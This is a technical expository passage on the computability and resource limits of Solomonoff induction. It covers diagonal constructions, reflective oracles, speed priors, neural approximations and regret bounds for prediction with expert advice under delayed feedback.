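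$M$'s predictions are limit-computable, so a person who needs one today can run the approximation and stop at some point. Sterkenburg objects that a computable rule for when to stop turns the whole procedure into a computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies. An uncomputable rule would preserve $M$'s guarantee for every computable source, but nobody could follow it. Computable approximations therefore lack this guarantee, though they can still be useful, since a sequence built against a particular predictor may never come up in practice.

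Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds that computable approximations don't always converge, which undermines a common defence against the worry about the choice of universal computer. That defence says that different versions of $M$ converge as data accumulate, so someone who answers the worry about computability by appealing to approximations can't simply rely on it.

More computing power doesn't solve the problem. With a halting oracle, a machine could calculate $M$'s predictions to any accuracy, but it could also generate sequences on which those predictions fail. One could then define a larger mixture over everything such machines can approximate from below, but they couldn't compute its predictions. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same problem arises with any deterministic oracle.

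### A market that bets against one investor

*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) applies the same construction to investment. The investor is a program that reads past prices and always halts with an exact number of shares to hold, where a negative number is a bet that the price will fall. The price moves up or down by 10% each period. A second program runs the investor's code, then lowers the price if the investor holds shares and raises it if the investor has bet on a fall. If the starting price is 100 and the investor holds one share, then bets against one share, then stays out, the prices are 100, 90, 99 and 108.9. The investor loses 10, then 9, then nothing. Svozil proves that every such investor program has a computable price path on which every position it takes loses money.

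This claim applies to one investor at a time. No single price path makes everyone lose, because an investor who holds shares and another who bets against them can't both lose on the same move. Anyone who has the program that generates the prices can calculate the next move and profit from it.

The theorem requires an investment program to compute its positions exactly. If the program only approximates them to any desired accuracy, no procedure can always tell a tiny position from zero. Svozil constructs an investor of this kind that gains in at least one period on every computable path with moves of the fixed size. Each such investor still has some computable path on which its total gain never rises above zero. Svozil describes the work as a reformulation for exposition, not a new impossibility theorem. The reformulation shows how much the market's success depends on running the investor's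 code, an advantage that real markets don't have.

### A learner missing from its own hypotheses

A computable learner can't give positive weight to every computable predictor, because it would then succeed on every computable sequence, which no computable learner can do. $M$ escapes this limit because it is uncomputable. As a result, although $M$'s probabilities for strings belong to its own class of hypotheses, a world containing a device that acts on $M$'s predictions generally falls outside that class.

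Suppose a device reads $M$'s prediction and then prints the bit to which $M$ assigns lower probability. $M$ never learns to predict the device. The convergence theorem doesn't apply, because this source isn't computable. Yet the device is easy to describe in words, and its description would be very short if programs could refer to $M$'s predictions.

The problem also arises when no one is trying to defeat the learner. If two learners use $M$ to predict each other and act on the results, neither has the other among its hypotheses. Game theorists say that a player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to what the other players actually do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players with such beliefs learn to predict each other in repeated games. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter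 and colleagues, 2025) describes how difficult it then was to find a large class of strategies with this property. The class has to include the best responses of players who are themselves uncertain over the whole class.

### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine, run on a given input, prints 1 with probability above a threshold $p$. If the machine always halts with a 0 or a 1, the oracle must answer correctly whenever the probability differs from $p$. When the two are equal, it may answer at random.

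This freedom to answer at random removes the contradiction. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer is wrong, because the machine never prints 1 after a yes and always prints 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and a random answer is allowed. Wyeth and colleagues note that every reflective oracle must answer this query yes or no with equal probability.

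The oracle also handles machines that may never halt. Suppose a machine prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle has to answer as if the machine printed 1 with some fixed probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and printed 0 the rest of the time. Each machine therefore defines a probability distribution that sums to 1.

*Reflective Oracles* suggested that a version of Solomonoff induction could use all these machines as hypotheses and still be one of them. Kusum describes such a predictor, building on a construction by Wyeth and colleagues. The predictor dominates every hypothesis in the class, and a machine with the oracle can calculate its predictions to any accuracy. Other hypotheses can therefore use those predictions and still belong to the class. Kusum also proves that there is a dominant predictor whose predictions are enough for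 a program to compute every hypothesis in the class.

Putnam's construction now has a different outcome. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether this predictor gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, and prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The machine is one of the predictor's own hypotheses, so the predictor's total squared error has a finite expected value. Whenever the prediction isn't exactly 1/2, the machine's next bit is certain and the prediction is off by more than 1/2. If the machine has a 100-bit description, this happens at most about 139 times in expectation, by the earlier calculation and again ignoring the constant. In every other round, the prediction is exactly 1/2 and the oracle's answer may be random. The probabilities of those answers must also approach 1/2, since otherwise the errors would keep adding up, so the machine ends up behaving almost like a fair coin.

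*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. One drawback, according to the paper, is that a reflective oracle arbitrarily divides up the probability of never halting, in a way unrelated to the simplicity of the programs. This doesn't prevent convergence when the true source always produces output, but it departs from Solomonoff's idea.

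Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative oracle that answers questions only about the predictions of a universal mixture. The mixture's hypotheses are machines that can consult this oracle, and programs that stop printing add nothing to the predictions. They prove that such an oracle exists for every lower semicomputable choice of starting weights. But all agents that share the oracle must start from the same weights, and for each bit, a machine must fix a limit on its questions before asking any. This limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future, which ordinary reflective oracles allow.

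Both repairs let a learner consider worlds that contain learners like itself, but neither produces a learner that a computer can run. If a reflective oracle were computable, Kusum's predictor would also be computable and would succeed on every computable sequence, which is impossible by Putnam's argument. Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so an ordinary computer can approach their answers but, as with $M$'s own predictions, can't tell how close it has come.

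## What is lost when Solomonoff induction is given a time limit?

A computer can run a version of Solomonoff induction that leaves out long programs and stops waiting for slow ones. Suppose each program reads the data so far and answers with a probability for the next bit. The learner uses only programs of at most $L$ bits. If a program hasn't answered after $t$ steps, the learner counts its answer as 1/2. The mixture then gives a string $x$ the probability

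$$M_{L,t}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L} 2^{-\ell(p)}\,p_t(x),$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the product of the probabilities that program $p$ gave to the successive bits of $x$. (Dividing by the total weight makes this a proper probability distribution, and can only raise it.)

The mixture dominates every program in the class, so its total log loss on any data exceeds each program's by at most that program's length, which is at most $L$ bits.

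Even with a time limit, each prediction can take about $2^L \cdot t$ steps, because the learner has to run every program. If $L = 100$, there can be $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, programs. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run each of them for a single step. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) write in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a time-limited approximation can compete with every short, fast predictor, but that its running time grows exponentially with the length of those predictors.

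If secure ciphers exist, no fast method can give the same guarantee. A stream cipher is a fast program that turns a short secret key into a long run of random-looking bits. The cipher and its key might together be a few thousand bits long, so a mixture that includes them as a program loses at most a few thousand bits on the cipher's output, however long the output is. A fast learner with the same guarantee would soon predict the output almost perfectly, which would break the cipher.

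The time limit also excludes programs that $M$ can use. One example is a 200-bit program that predicts a sequence whose bit on day $n$ is the $2^n$-th binary digit of π. With $L = 200$ and $t = 10^{12}$, this program starts to exceed the time limit around day 40 by known methods, long before the mixture has seen enough data to single it out. From then on, the mixture can do little better than guess and loses about a bit a day, while $M$ loses only about 200 bits in total.

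Putnam's construction still works against the mixture, but the program that generates the sequence has to run the mixture first, which takes far more than $t$ steps. The program is therefore too slow to be in the class, even though it can easily be shorter than $L$ bits, since it needs little more than the algorithm for the mixture and the values of $L$ and $t$.

### The speed prior

Any fixed limit of $t$ steps per prediction eventually excludes even modest programs. A program that rereads all the data before each prediction needs at least $n$ steps on day $n$, so it fails once $n$ exceeds $t$. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior replaces the fixed limit with a penalty that grows with running time. He introduced it in a 2000 report, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, and devoted a paper to it in 2002.

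The definition uses a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, it runs every program of $\ell \le i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps, so in phase 10 a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. A program of $\ell$ bits that takes $t$ steps to print $x$ first succeeds in about phase $\ell + \log_2 t$. Doubling a program's running time therefore delays it as much as adding one bit to its length. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, and Schmidhuber gives it half the weight:

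$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the inner sum covers the programs that print $x$ in phase $i$. Schmidhuber chose these weights to satisfy a postulate: the total prior probability of everything that takes longer than $t$ to compute should be inversely proportional to $t$.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that, up to a constant factor, a program of $\ell$ bits that prints $x$ in $t$ steps adds $2^{-2\ell}/t$ to this sum. The length counts twice, once through the phase and once through the program's own weight. They proposed a variant in which it counts once:

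$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. Under either prior, if some program prints the first $n$ bits within $n^2$ steps, the share of the weight on programs that need $n^3$ steps or more shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

Suppose a 200-bit program prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence in $n^2$ steps. The total log loss of $S_{Kt}$ is then at most $200 + 2\log_2 n$ bits, which is about 240 bits after a million bits of the sequence and about 280 after a trillion. The bound for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ after a million bits is about 440 bits, plus a constant. But printing the first $n$ of the far digits of π takes roughly $2^n$ steps, so the penalty for running time grows by about one bit with each digit, and the bound is no better than the one for guessing.

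### Which sequences they predict, and how long it takes

Filan and colleagues proved that both priors make at most on the order of $\log n$ errors in the first $n$ bits of any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. For random sources, they have a guarantee only for $S_{Kt}$. It covers every distribution $\mu$ whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can calculate to within a constant factor. If a predictor that knows $\mu$ expects to make $E_n$ errors in $n$ bits, the expected number for $S_{Kt}$ is higher by at most

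$$2D_n + 2\sqrt{E_n D_n}, \qquad D_n = O(\log n).$$

For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the informed predictor always predicts heads and makes an average of 300,000 errors in a million tosses. If $D_n$ were 100, the learner would average at most about 11,150 more.

The proof is another dominance argument. A program can print $x$ if it contains the instructions for sampling from $\mu$ and the roughly $-\log_2 \mu(x)$ random bits that lead to $x$. This program runs in polynomial time, so $S_{Kt}(x)$ is at least $\mu(x)$ divided by a polynomial in $n$, and the logarithm of that polynomial gives $D_n$. With $S_{\text{Fast}}$, every random bit counts twice, so $\mu(x)^2$ replaces $\mu(x)$. For a fair coin, the bound then allows an extra bit of loss per toss, so it guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues left open whether $S_{\text{Fast}}$ can predict random sources and suspected that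 it can't.

| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ (Schmidhuber) | $S_{Kt}$ (Filan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on polynomial-time sequences | Order of $\log n$ | Order of $\log n$ |
| Random sources | No useful bound | Extra errors of order $\sqrt{n \log n}$ at most |
| Time to approximate, any string | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time to approximate, polynomial-time sequences | Polynomial | Exponential |

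The times in the table are upper limits that come from running FAST until the remaining phases can't add much. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, the phases after phase $k$ add at most $2^{-k}$ in total. For $S_{Kt}$, they could add as much as about $1/k$, because there are so many long programs and some might be quick. On a patternless string of 20 bits, the method needs roughly 40 phases for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ but over a million for $S_{Kt}$, and each phase takes about twice as long as the last.

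Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time, even approximately. If one could, Putnam's construction would produce a sequence, computable in polynomial time, on which that prior predicted every bit wrongly. But each prior makes only about $\log n$ errors on the first $n$ bits of any sequence computable in polynomial time.

Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 predictor by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time and succeeds on every source with a short enough program and a running time below a chosen polynomial. Program length may grow only logarithmically with the length $n$ of the data, which keeps the search manageable because there are only about $n^3$ programs of $3\log_2 n$ bits. But someone has to choose the polynomial before seeing any data, and the predictor has no guarantee for sources that exceed that time limit.

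### Is a time penalty a belief about the world?

Schmidhuber argued that if a machine computes our universe, and its programmer runs all possible universes using FAST, the most efficient way to do so, then observers should expect to find themselves in a universe that is quick to compute. In *The New AI* (2003), he drew three predictions from this. Apparent randomness, such as the timing of neutron decay, should come from a short and fast pseudorandom generator. Large-scale quantum computing should not work well. The chance that the universe will last $2^n$ times longer than it already has should be at most $2^{-n}$.

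These predictions make the speed prior hard to accept as a neutral starting point. The standard way to simulate 300 two-state quantum particles on an ordinary computer tracks $2^{300}$ numbers, so the prior penalizes quantum mechanics by at least 300 bits for this system, and by another bit for every particle added. Physicists don't count this computation time against the theory, and it isn't clear why they should. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes the speed prior as the most "conservative" of the priors it compares, since accepting it amounts to believing that any faster way to compress the data would already have been found.

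The speed prior's penalty on running time is easier to defend as a concession to limited computing resources. In a talk published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber called the prior a reasonable way of "translating resource limitations into a priori probabilities". A program that can't finish in time is no help with today's forecast, so a learner loses little by ignoring it. But the limits of the learner's computer are no reason to think the program is wrong. Someone told that the bits are far digits of π can be certain which program produces them and still have to give the next bit a probability of 1/2, because they can't compute it in time. The speed prior makes much the same forecast by treating the true program as improbable. If the penalty only reflects limited resources, its rate of one bit per doubling of running time is also a convention, and a learner with a faster computer would have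 reason to change it.

### Networks trained on random programs

The methods so far require the learner to search through programs again for each forecast. Training a neural network moves most of this computation to before the first forecast. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues generated random programs in a simple language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. These outputs follow the probabilities of a mixture of short programs with a time limit, so a network with the lowest possible expected log loss would reproduce that mixture without running any of the programs.

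As the limits on length and time grow, the mixture approaches $M$, and the normalised predictions approach those of $M'$. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the network's predictions would also approach those of $M'$, assuming unlimited data, a network able to represent the mixture, and a training method that finds the right weights. They call the last two assumptions unrealistic.

The experiments used several kinds of network in three sizes, and larger networks generally had lower regret. For one family of random sources, an exact optimal predictor is known. The largest transformer (the type of network behind language models) matched that predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols the transformers failed, while the LSTM, an older design, performed better.

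No exact optimum was available for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the ideal loss from the length of the program that generated each output, after removing redundant instructions. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, but they could still be well short of the ideal. Many other programs can produce the same output, and the ideal mixture includes all of them, so its loss may be well below the bound.

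The mixtures with and without a time penalty can be compared exactly if the programs are short enough. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) uses a language with five instructions and a halt symbol, in which a ten-instruction program counts as 29 bits. There are about 9.8 million programs of that length, so a computer can run them all and calculate either mixture.

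Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that ordinary language models, trained on human text, already approximate $M$. They use a model to construct a set of programs that print a text $x$. Each program contains the model, a compressed version of $x$, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. The model's log loss on $x$ determines the length of the compressed text, so training shortens the programs and raises their total weight. That weight cannot exceed $M(x)$, because other programs also print $x$. Wan and Mei conclude that training moves the total towards $M(x)$, and that the model's predictions approximate those of $M$.

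The problem is that the argument builds the trained weights into the universal computer, so they no longer count towards program length. If the computer is chosen beforehand, the guarantee is looser by about the size of the weights, which is 112 billion bits for a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. The same construction works for any computable predictor, including one that always outputs 1/2. It gives a lower bound on $M(x)$ that improves as loss falls, but it doesn't show that the bound is ever close to $M(x)$.

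Ebtekar and colleagues defend something similar to the disputed step. They give the universal computer access to all the information a learner already has, and prove that a rival can then beat Solomonoff induction only to the extent that the rival's code contains further information about the data. This is a good reason to build in what one knows before the data arrive. They offer only preliminary evidence, not proof, that a particular trained network is near the resulting ideal.

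### A small average error can hide a large one

Suppose a network does come close to the ideal on average. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked how well it must then predict any particular source. They take a universal mixture $\xi$ of all the distributions that a program can sample from, with weights $w_\mu$ proportional to $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The network, or any other predictor $\rho$, satisfies

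$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \rho) \le \eta,$$

which means that on data drawn from $\xi$ itself, the expected total log loss of $\rho$ exceeds that of $\xi$ by at most $\eta$ bits. They prove that for every source $\mu$ in the mixture, the expected total squared error of $\rho$ (adding the errors on both possible bits) is at most

$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu} + \frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right) = O\!\left(K(\mu) + \eta\,2^{K(\mu)}\right).$$

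The first term is the usual error from learning $\mu$. The second is the error added by approximation, and it is exponential in $K(\mu)$. For a source with weight $2^{-100}$ and an $\eta$ of one millionth of a bit, the second term is over $10^{24}$, so the bound is uninformative for any realistic amount of data.

The proof of the bound attaches a hidden label to data that came from $\mu$, which happens with probability $w_\mu$. Extra loss on labelled data therefore adds to the average only in proportion to $w_\mu$. Since the average is at most $\eta$, the extra loss on labelled data can reach $\eta/w_\mu$ but not exceed it. The logarithmic term accounts for $\rho$ not having access to the label.

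Li and Teng also show that the exponential term is unavoidable. For every $\eta > 0$, there are infinitely many sources $\mu$ for which some predictor within the limit has a total error of at least a constant times $K(\mu) + \eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$. The bad predictor may differ for each source. The construction starts with a string $y$ to which $\xi$ assigns a very low probability $q$. The source $\mu$ always prints $y$ and then zeros forever. The predictor $\rho$ copies $\xi$ everywhere except after $y$, where it assigns probability 1/2 to each of the next $N$ bits for as long as the zeros continue.

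Under $\xi$, the data reach each altered prediction with probability at most $q$, and each adds at most one bit of loss, so the total expected extra loss is at most $qN$. Setting $N$ to $\eta/q$, rounded down, keeps this total within the limit $\eta$. But if the source is $\mu$, the data always begin with $y$, and all $N$ altered predictions are wrong by 1/2. For example, if $q = 2^{-30}$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the predictor can answer 1/2 about 10.7 million times in a row even though it receives only zeros.

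The last step is to find strings for which $q$ is as small as about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Li and Teng use strings made of $m$ ones, a zero and then $m$ arbitrary bits. There are $2^m$ of these for each $m$, so at least one has no description shorter than $m$ bits. None of the strings is the beginning of another, so a standard theorem limits the probability of each string $y$ to a constant times $2^{-K(y)}$. Describing the source $\mu$ takes only a constant number of bits more than describing $y$, so the probability is also at most a constant times $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

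If sources are drawn with probabilities $w_\mu$, replacing $\xi$ with $\rho$ raises the expected squared error, averaged over sources, by at most $0.7\eta$. Predictions can therefore be good on average but terrible on a rare source. When the test sources come from another distribution that gives no source more than $C$ times its training weight, the extra error is at most of order $\log C + C\eta$. Devoting 1% of the training data to a neglected family of sources limits $C$ to 100 for that family. Changing the universal computer can make $C$ much larger. If translating between two computers takes 10 bits of code, $C$ can be as high as $4^{10}$, or about a million, whereas the exact mixture's loss would rise by only about 10 bits.

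No computable predictor meets Li and Teng's condition for any finite $\eta$ over an infinite sequence. For any such predictor, Putnam's construction gives a computable source on which the total squared error grows by at least 1/2 with every bit, but the theorem would keep that total finite if the predictor met the condition. For a real network, the upper bound is useful only over a fixed number of bits $n$, with $\eta$ as the extra loss over those bits. If the source that defeats the network has complexity $K$, $\eta$ must eventually grow at least in proportion to $n\,2^{-K}$. For a network with billions of weights, $K$ may be in the billions, and no test on average data could detect growth that slow.

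## What does a regret bound promise, and what do late answers do to it?

A regret bound limits how much worse a learner can do than the predictors it is compared with, on any data. The bounds on total log loss for $M$ and its time-limited versions belong to a larger theory called prediction with expert advice. In each round, the learner sees the forecasts of several experts before making its own. The outcome then arrives, and the learner and each expert incur a loss. An "expert" can be a program, a statistical model or a rule that always answers 0.

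The theory assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise. They can come from a random process, a deterministic one, or an opponent who adapts to the learner's behaviour (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, 2006). Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues also analyse this worst-case setting in *How to Use Expert Advice* (1997).

A simple case shows that a bound can be proved even with so little assumed. Suppose the outcomes are bits and one of 1,000 experts never makes a mistake, though the learner doesn't know which one. The learner can follow the majority of the experts that have been right every time so far. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of those experts are wrong and drop out. Ten halvings would leave fewer than one expert, but the perfect one always remains, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes, even over a million rounds.

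If no expert is perfect, this rule could eliminate all of them. The learner can instead halve an expert's weight after each mistake and follow the weighted majority. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a bound under which the learner makes at most 72 mistakes if the best of the 1,000 experts makes 20.

### The regret of a mixture

Logarithmic loss allows a much tighter guarantee. Give each expert $i$ a positive starting weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and let $P_i(x)$ be the product of the probabilities that expert $i$ gave to the successive outcomes in $x$. The learner uses the mixture

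$$P(x) = \sum_i w_i P_i(x).$$

In each round, the forecaster predicts with the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. It then multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the outcome, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

No term in the sum is negative, so $P(x) \ge w_i P_i(x)$ for every expert. Taking $-\ln$ of both sides gives

$$-\ln P(x) \;\le\; -\ln P_i(x) + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

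The left side is the learner's total loss, so its regret against expert $i$ is at most $\ln(1/w_i)$, or $\log_2(1/w_i)$ in bits. This holds on every sequence, at every length and against all the experts at once. With 1,000 equally weighted experts, the learner's total loss never exceeds the best expert's by more than 10 bits.

In general, no learner can guarantee less than about 10 bits of regret against 1,000 experts. If each expert gives probability 1 to a different sequence, any learner must give at least one of those sequences a probability of 1/1,000 or less. On that sequence, the learner's log loss is at least about 10 bits, while the expert that predicted it has a loss of zero.

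Solomonoff's dominance inequality has the same form. In Levin's version, the experts are the lower semicomputable semimeasures and $\log_2(1/w)$ is just $K(\mu)$.

### Betting against the learner

The same inequality limits how much money anyone can make by betting against the mixture. Suppose again that the learner's probabilities are ticket prices, with one ticket for each value of the next bit, and that a ticket pays \$1 if the bit takes that value. A rival starts with one dollar and in each round spends all its money on the two tickets, divided in proportion to its own probabilities.

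If the learner gives a 1 probability 0.5 and the rival gives it 0.8, a 1 multiplies the rival's money by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and a 0 multiplies it by 0.4. After the whole sequence $x$, the rival has

$$\frac{P_i(x)}{P(x)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_i}$$

dollars. One of 1,000 equally weighted rivals can therefore never have more than \$1,000, however many rounds it bets for. The learner's regret in bits is the number of times the rival has doubled its money. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give the equivalent result for two gamblers at a series of horse races: the ratio of their fortunes depends only on how they divided their money, not on the odds.

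Having to bet all its money doesn't really restrict a rival. It can hold back any amount by dividing that amount in proportion to the learner's prices, since it then gets exactly the same amount back whatever happens.

A rival with weight $2^{-100}$ could in principle turn its dollar into about $10^{30}$ dollars before reaching the limit. The inequality only rules out winnings that grow without bound, and the definition of a logical inductor rules out something similar for traders.

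### Exponential weights

For other kinds of loss, such as squared error, a learner can use the exponential-weights algorithm. After each round, expert $i$ has weight $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is its total loss so far and $\eta$ is a positive number called the learning rate. The learner's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. Under logarithmic loss with $\eta = 1$, $e^{-L_i}$ equals $P_i(x)$, so the algorithm reproduces the equally weighted mixture.

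Suppose every loss is between 0 and 1, and the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the losses (the loss is "convex"). With $N$ experts and $T$ rounds, the regret against the best expert is then at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The proof tracks the experts' total weight, $W_t = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_i}$ after round $t$. It starts at $N$. At the end it is at least the weight of the best expert, whose total loss is $L_{\min}$, so

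$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} \;\ge\; -\eta L_{\min} - \ln N.$$

The total weight also can't stay high if the learner does badly. Each round multiplies it by the weighted average of $e^{-\eta \ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is expert $i$'s loss in that round. A standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that the logarithm of this average is at most $-\eta\bar{\ell} + \eta^2/8$, where $\bar{\ell}$ is the experts' weighted average loss. By convexity, the learner's own loss is at most $\bar{\ell}$. Adding up all the rounds gives

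$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} \;\le\; -\eta L_{\text{learner}} + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by $\eta$ gives the bound. Under logarithmic loss there is no $\eta^2/8$ term, because with $\eta = 1$ the logarithm of the average equals the learner's loss with its sign reversed. The mixture's regret therefore doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

A high learning rate makes the learner overreact to lucky streaks, and a low one makes it slow to abandon bad experts. The bound is lowest at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, where it equals

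$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

With $N = 1{,}000$ experts and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, the bound $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ is about 186, or 0.019 per round. A million experts would raise it only to about 263. If the learner doesn't know the number of rounds in advance, it can lower its learning rate $\eta$ as it goes, which roughly doubles the bound. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no method can improve on $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ for convex losses in general, but a learner can do better in easy cases. If it knows that the best of 1,000 experts will have a total loss of 100, it can choose $\eta$ so that its regret is at most about 44.

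### When every expert is poor

Low regret does not ensure low loss if the best expert is bad. If the best of the 1,000 experts loses 4,000 over the 10,000 rounds, the bound guarantees only that the learner loses at most about 4,186.

Suppose one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the data alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. With absolute error as the loss, each expert loses 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Exponential weights keeps the two weights nearly equal, so the learner forecasts close to 1/2 forever and also loses about 5,000. Its regret is small, yet it never learns this simple pattern. The experts are misspecified, since neither describes the data correctly. Adding an expert that predicts alternation would let the learner predict the pattern and would barely change the bound, but someone has to think of that expert, or the learner has to run a large class of programs that includes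 it.

A bound on total regret also doesn't limit the loss on any particular question. The 186 units could all fall on the 186 questions that matter most. An expert that is excellent on one question in a thousand but poor on the rest will have a high total loss, so the learner may give it almost no weight even on the questions it answers well.

### Three levels of difficulty

All these proofs also assume that each outcome arrives before the next forecast, so the learner can update its weights in time. This assumption fails when the questions are about slow computations. If the question on day $n$ is about the $2^n$-th binary digit of π, and the learner works at a constant speed, it may have to make a huge number of further forecasts before it can check the one from day 50.

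Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, distinguished three levels of difficulty while looking for a resource-bounded version of Solomonoff induction. A program $E$, called the environment, answers question $n$ with a bit, $E(n)$. The learner has about $A(n)^2$ steps to give a probability that $E(n)$ is 1, and the competing algorithms have about $A(n)$. $A$ grows so fast that $A(n+1)$ is much larger than $A(n)^2$.

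| Level | Assumption about $E$ | When the learner can get the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $E(n)$ takes at most $A(n+1)$ steps | Before the next question |
| 2 | $E(n)$ always halts | Eventually, perhaps after many more questions |
| 3 | $E(n)$ may run forever, but only answers that arrive count | Eventually, or never |

Suppose $A(2) = 10^9$ and $A(3) = 10^{27}$. On question 2 the learner has about $10^{18}$ steps, but finding the answer may take $10^{27}$, so it has to guess. On question 3 it has about $10^{54}$ steps, more than enough to find the answer to question 2.

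Mathematics is at level 3. The environment can search for proofs and answer 1 if it proves a sentence and 0 if it refutes the sentence, but it runs forever on sentences that the axioms don't settle. Garrabrant cared most about this environment but thought that a solution at level 2 would bring most of the benefit.

At level 1, the mixture argument still works, and *Subsequence Induction (draft)* strengthens it by letting programs decline to answer. The learner forecasts with the weighted average of the programs that do answer. It then multiplies each answering program's weight by the probability that program gave the outcome, divided by the probability the learner gave it, and leaves the other programs' weights unchanged.

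As with money in the betting game, the programs that answer only pass weight among themselves, so the total stays at 1. A program that starts with weight $w$ can never have a weight above 1, so the learner's regret on the questions this program chose to answer is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. A program that is good at one question in a thousand can therefore answer only those, and the learner will do nearly as well on them. The draft reports that all attempts to extend this method beyond level 1 had failed.

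### A guess that looks like evidence

One of the methods that failed at level 2 was inspired by Solomonoff induction. Garrabrant (2015) tried it in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. It samples programs at random, with shorter ones more likely. The programs can toss coins to choose their answers, and the method favours those whose answers turn out to be right.

Let $b$ and $c$ be two hard bits, each of which looks to any fast program like a coin that comes up 1 a third of the time. An early question asks whether exactly one of $b$ and $c$ is 1. The best forecast for "yes" is 4/9. A much later question asks for $b$ itself. By then a program has time to compute $c$ but not $b$, so the best forecast that $b$ is 1 is still 1/3. The answer to the early question hasn't arrived either, because it depends on $b$.

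If the program finds that $c = 0$, the two questions have the same answer. If it repeats its earlier guess, it gets both right or both wrong, but if it makes a fresh guess, it has to guess correctly twice to get both right. If $c = 1$, the answers are opposite, so it gets both right or both wrong by reversing its earlier guess.

Repeating or reversing the old guess makes a program at least 1.5 times as likely to get both answers right. Over many such pairs of questions, the programs that do this come to dominate. The method eventually gives the later question a probability of 4/9 or 5/9 instead of 1/3, even though the earlier random guess contains no information about $b$.

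### Delays of a fixed length

Late answers are also common in practice. A website that recommends articles must serve new visitors before it knows what earlier ones clicked on. If every answer arrives exactly $d$ rounds late, the learner can run $d+1$ separate copies of its algorithm in rotation, so that each copy has the answer to its last forecast before its next turn. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, credit this method to Weinberger and Ordentlich, who showed in 2002 that it is optimal when the learner eventually sees how every possible forecast would have done.

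With a delay of 99 rounds, the earlier example needs 100 copies of exponential weights, each making 100 forecasts. The regret bound for each copy is about 18.6, so the total is about 1,860, compared with 186 without the delay. The average bound per round is less than 0.19 and shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

For delays that vary, Joulani and colleagues start a new copy of the learner whenever every existing copy has a forecast that is still unanswered. The regret bound becomes useless if the delays keep growing. For example, if half the answers are still missing after 10,000 rounds, there are about 5,000 copies, and each has made only about two forecasts. The bound is then more than 13,000, but a learner can't lose more than 10,000 in that many rounds.

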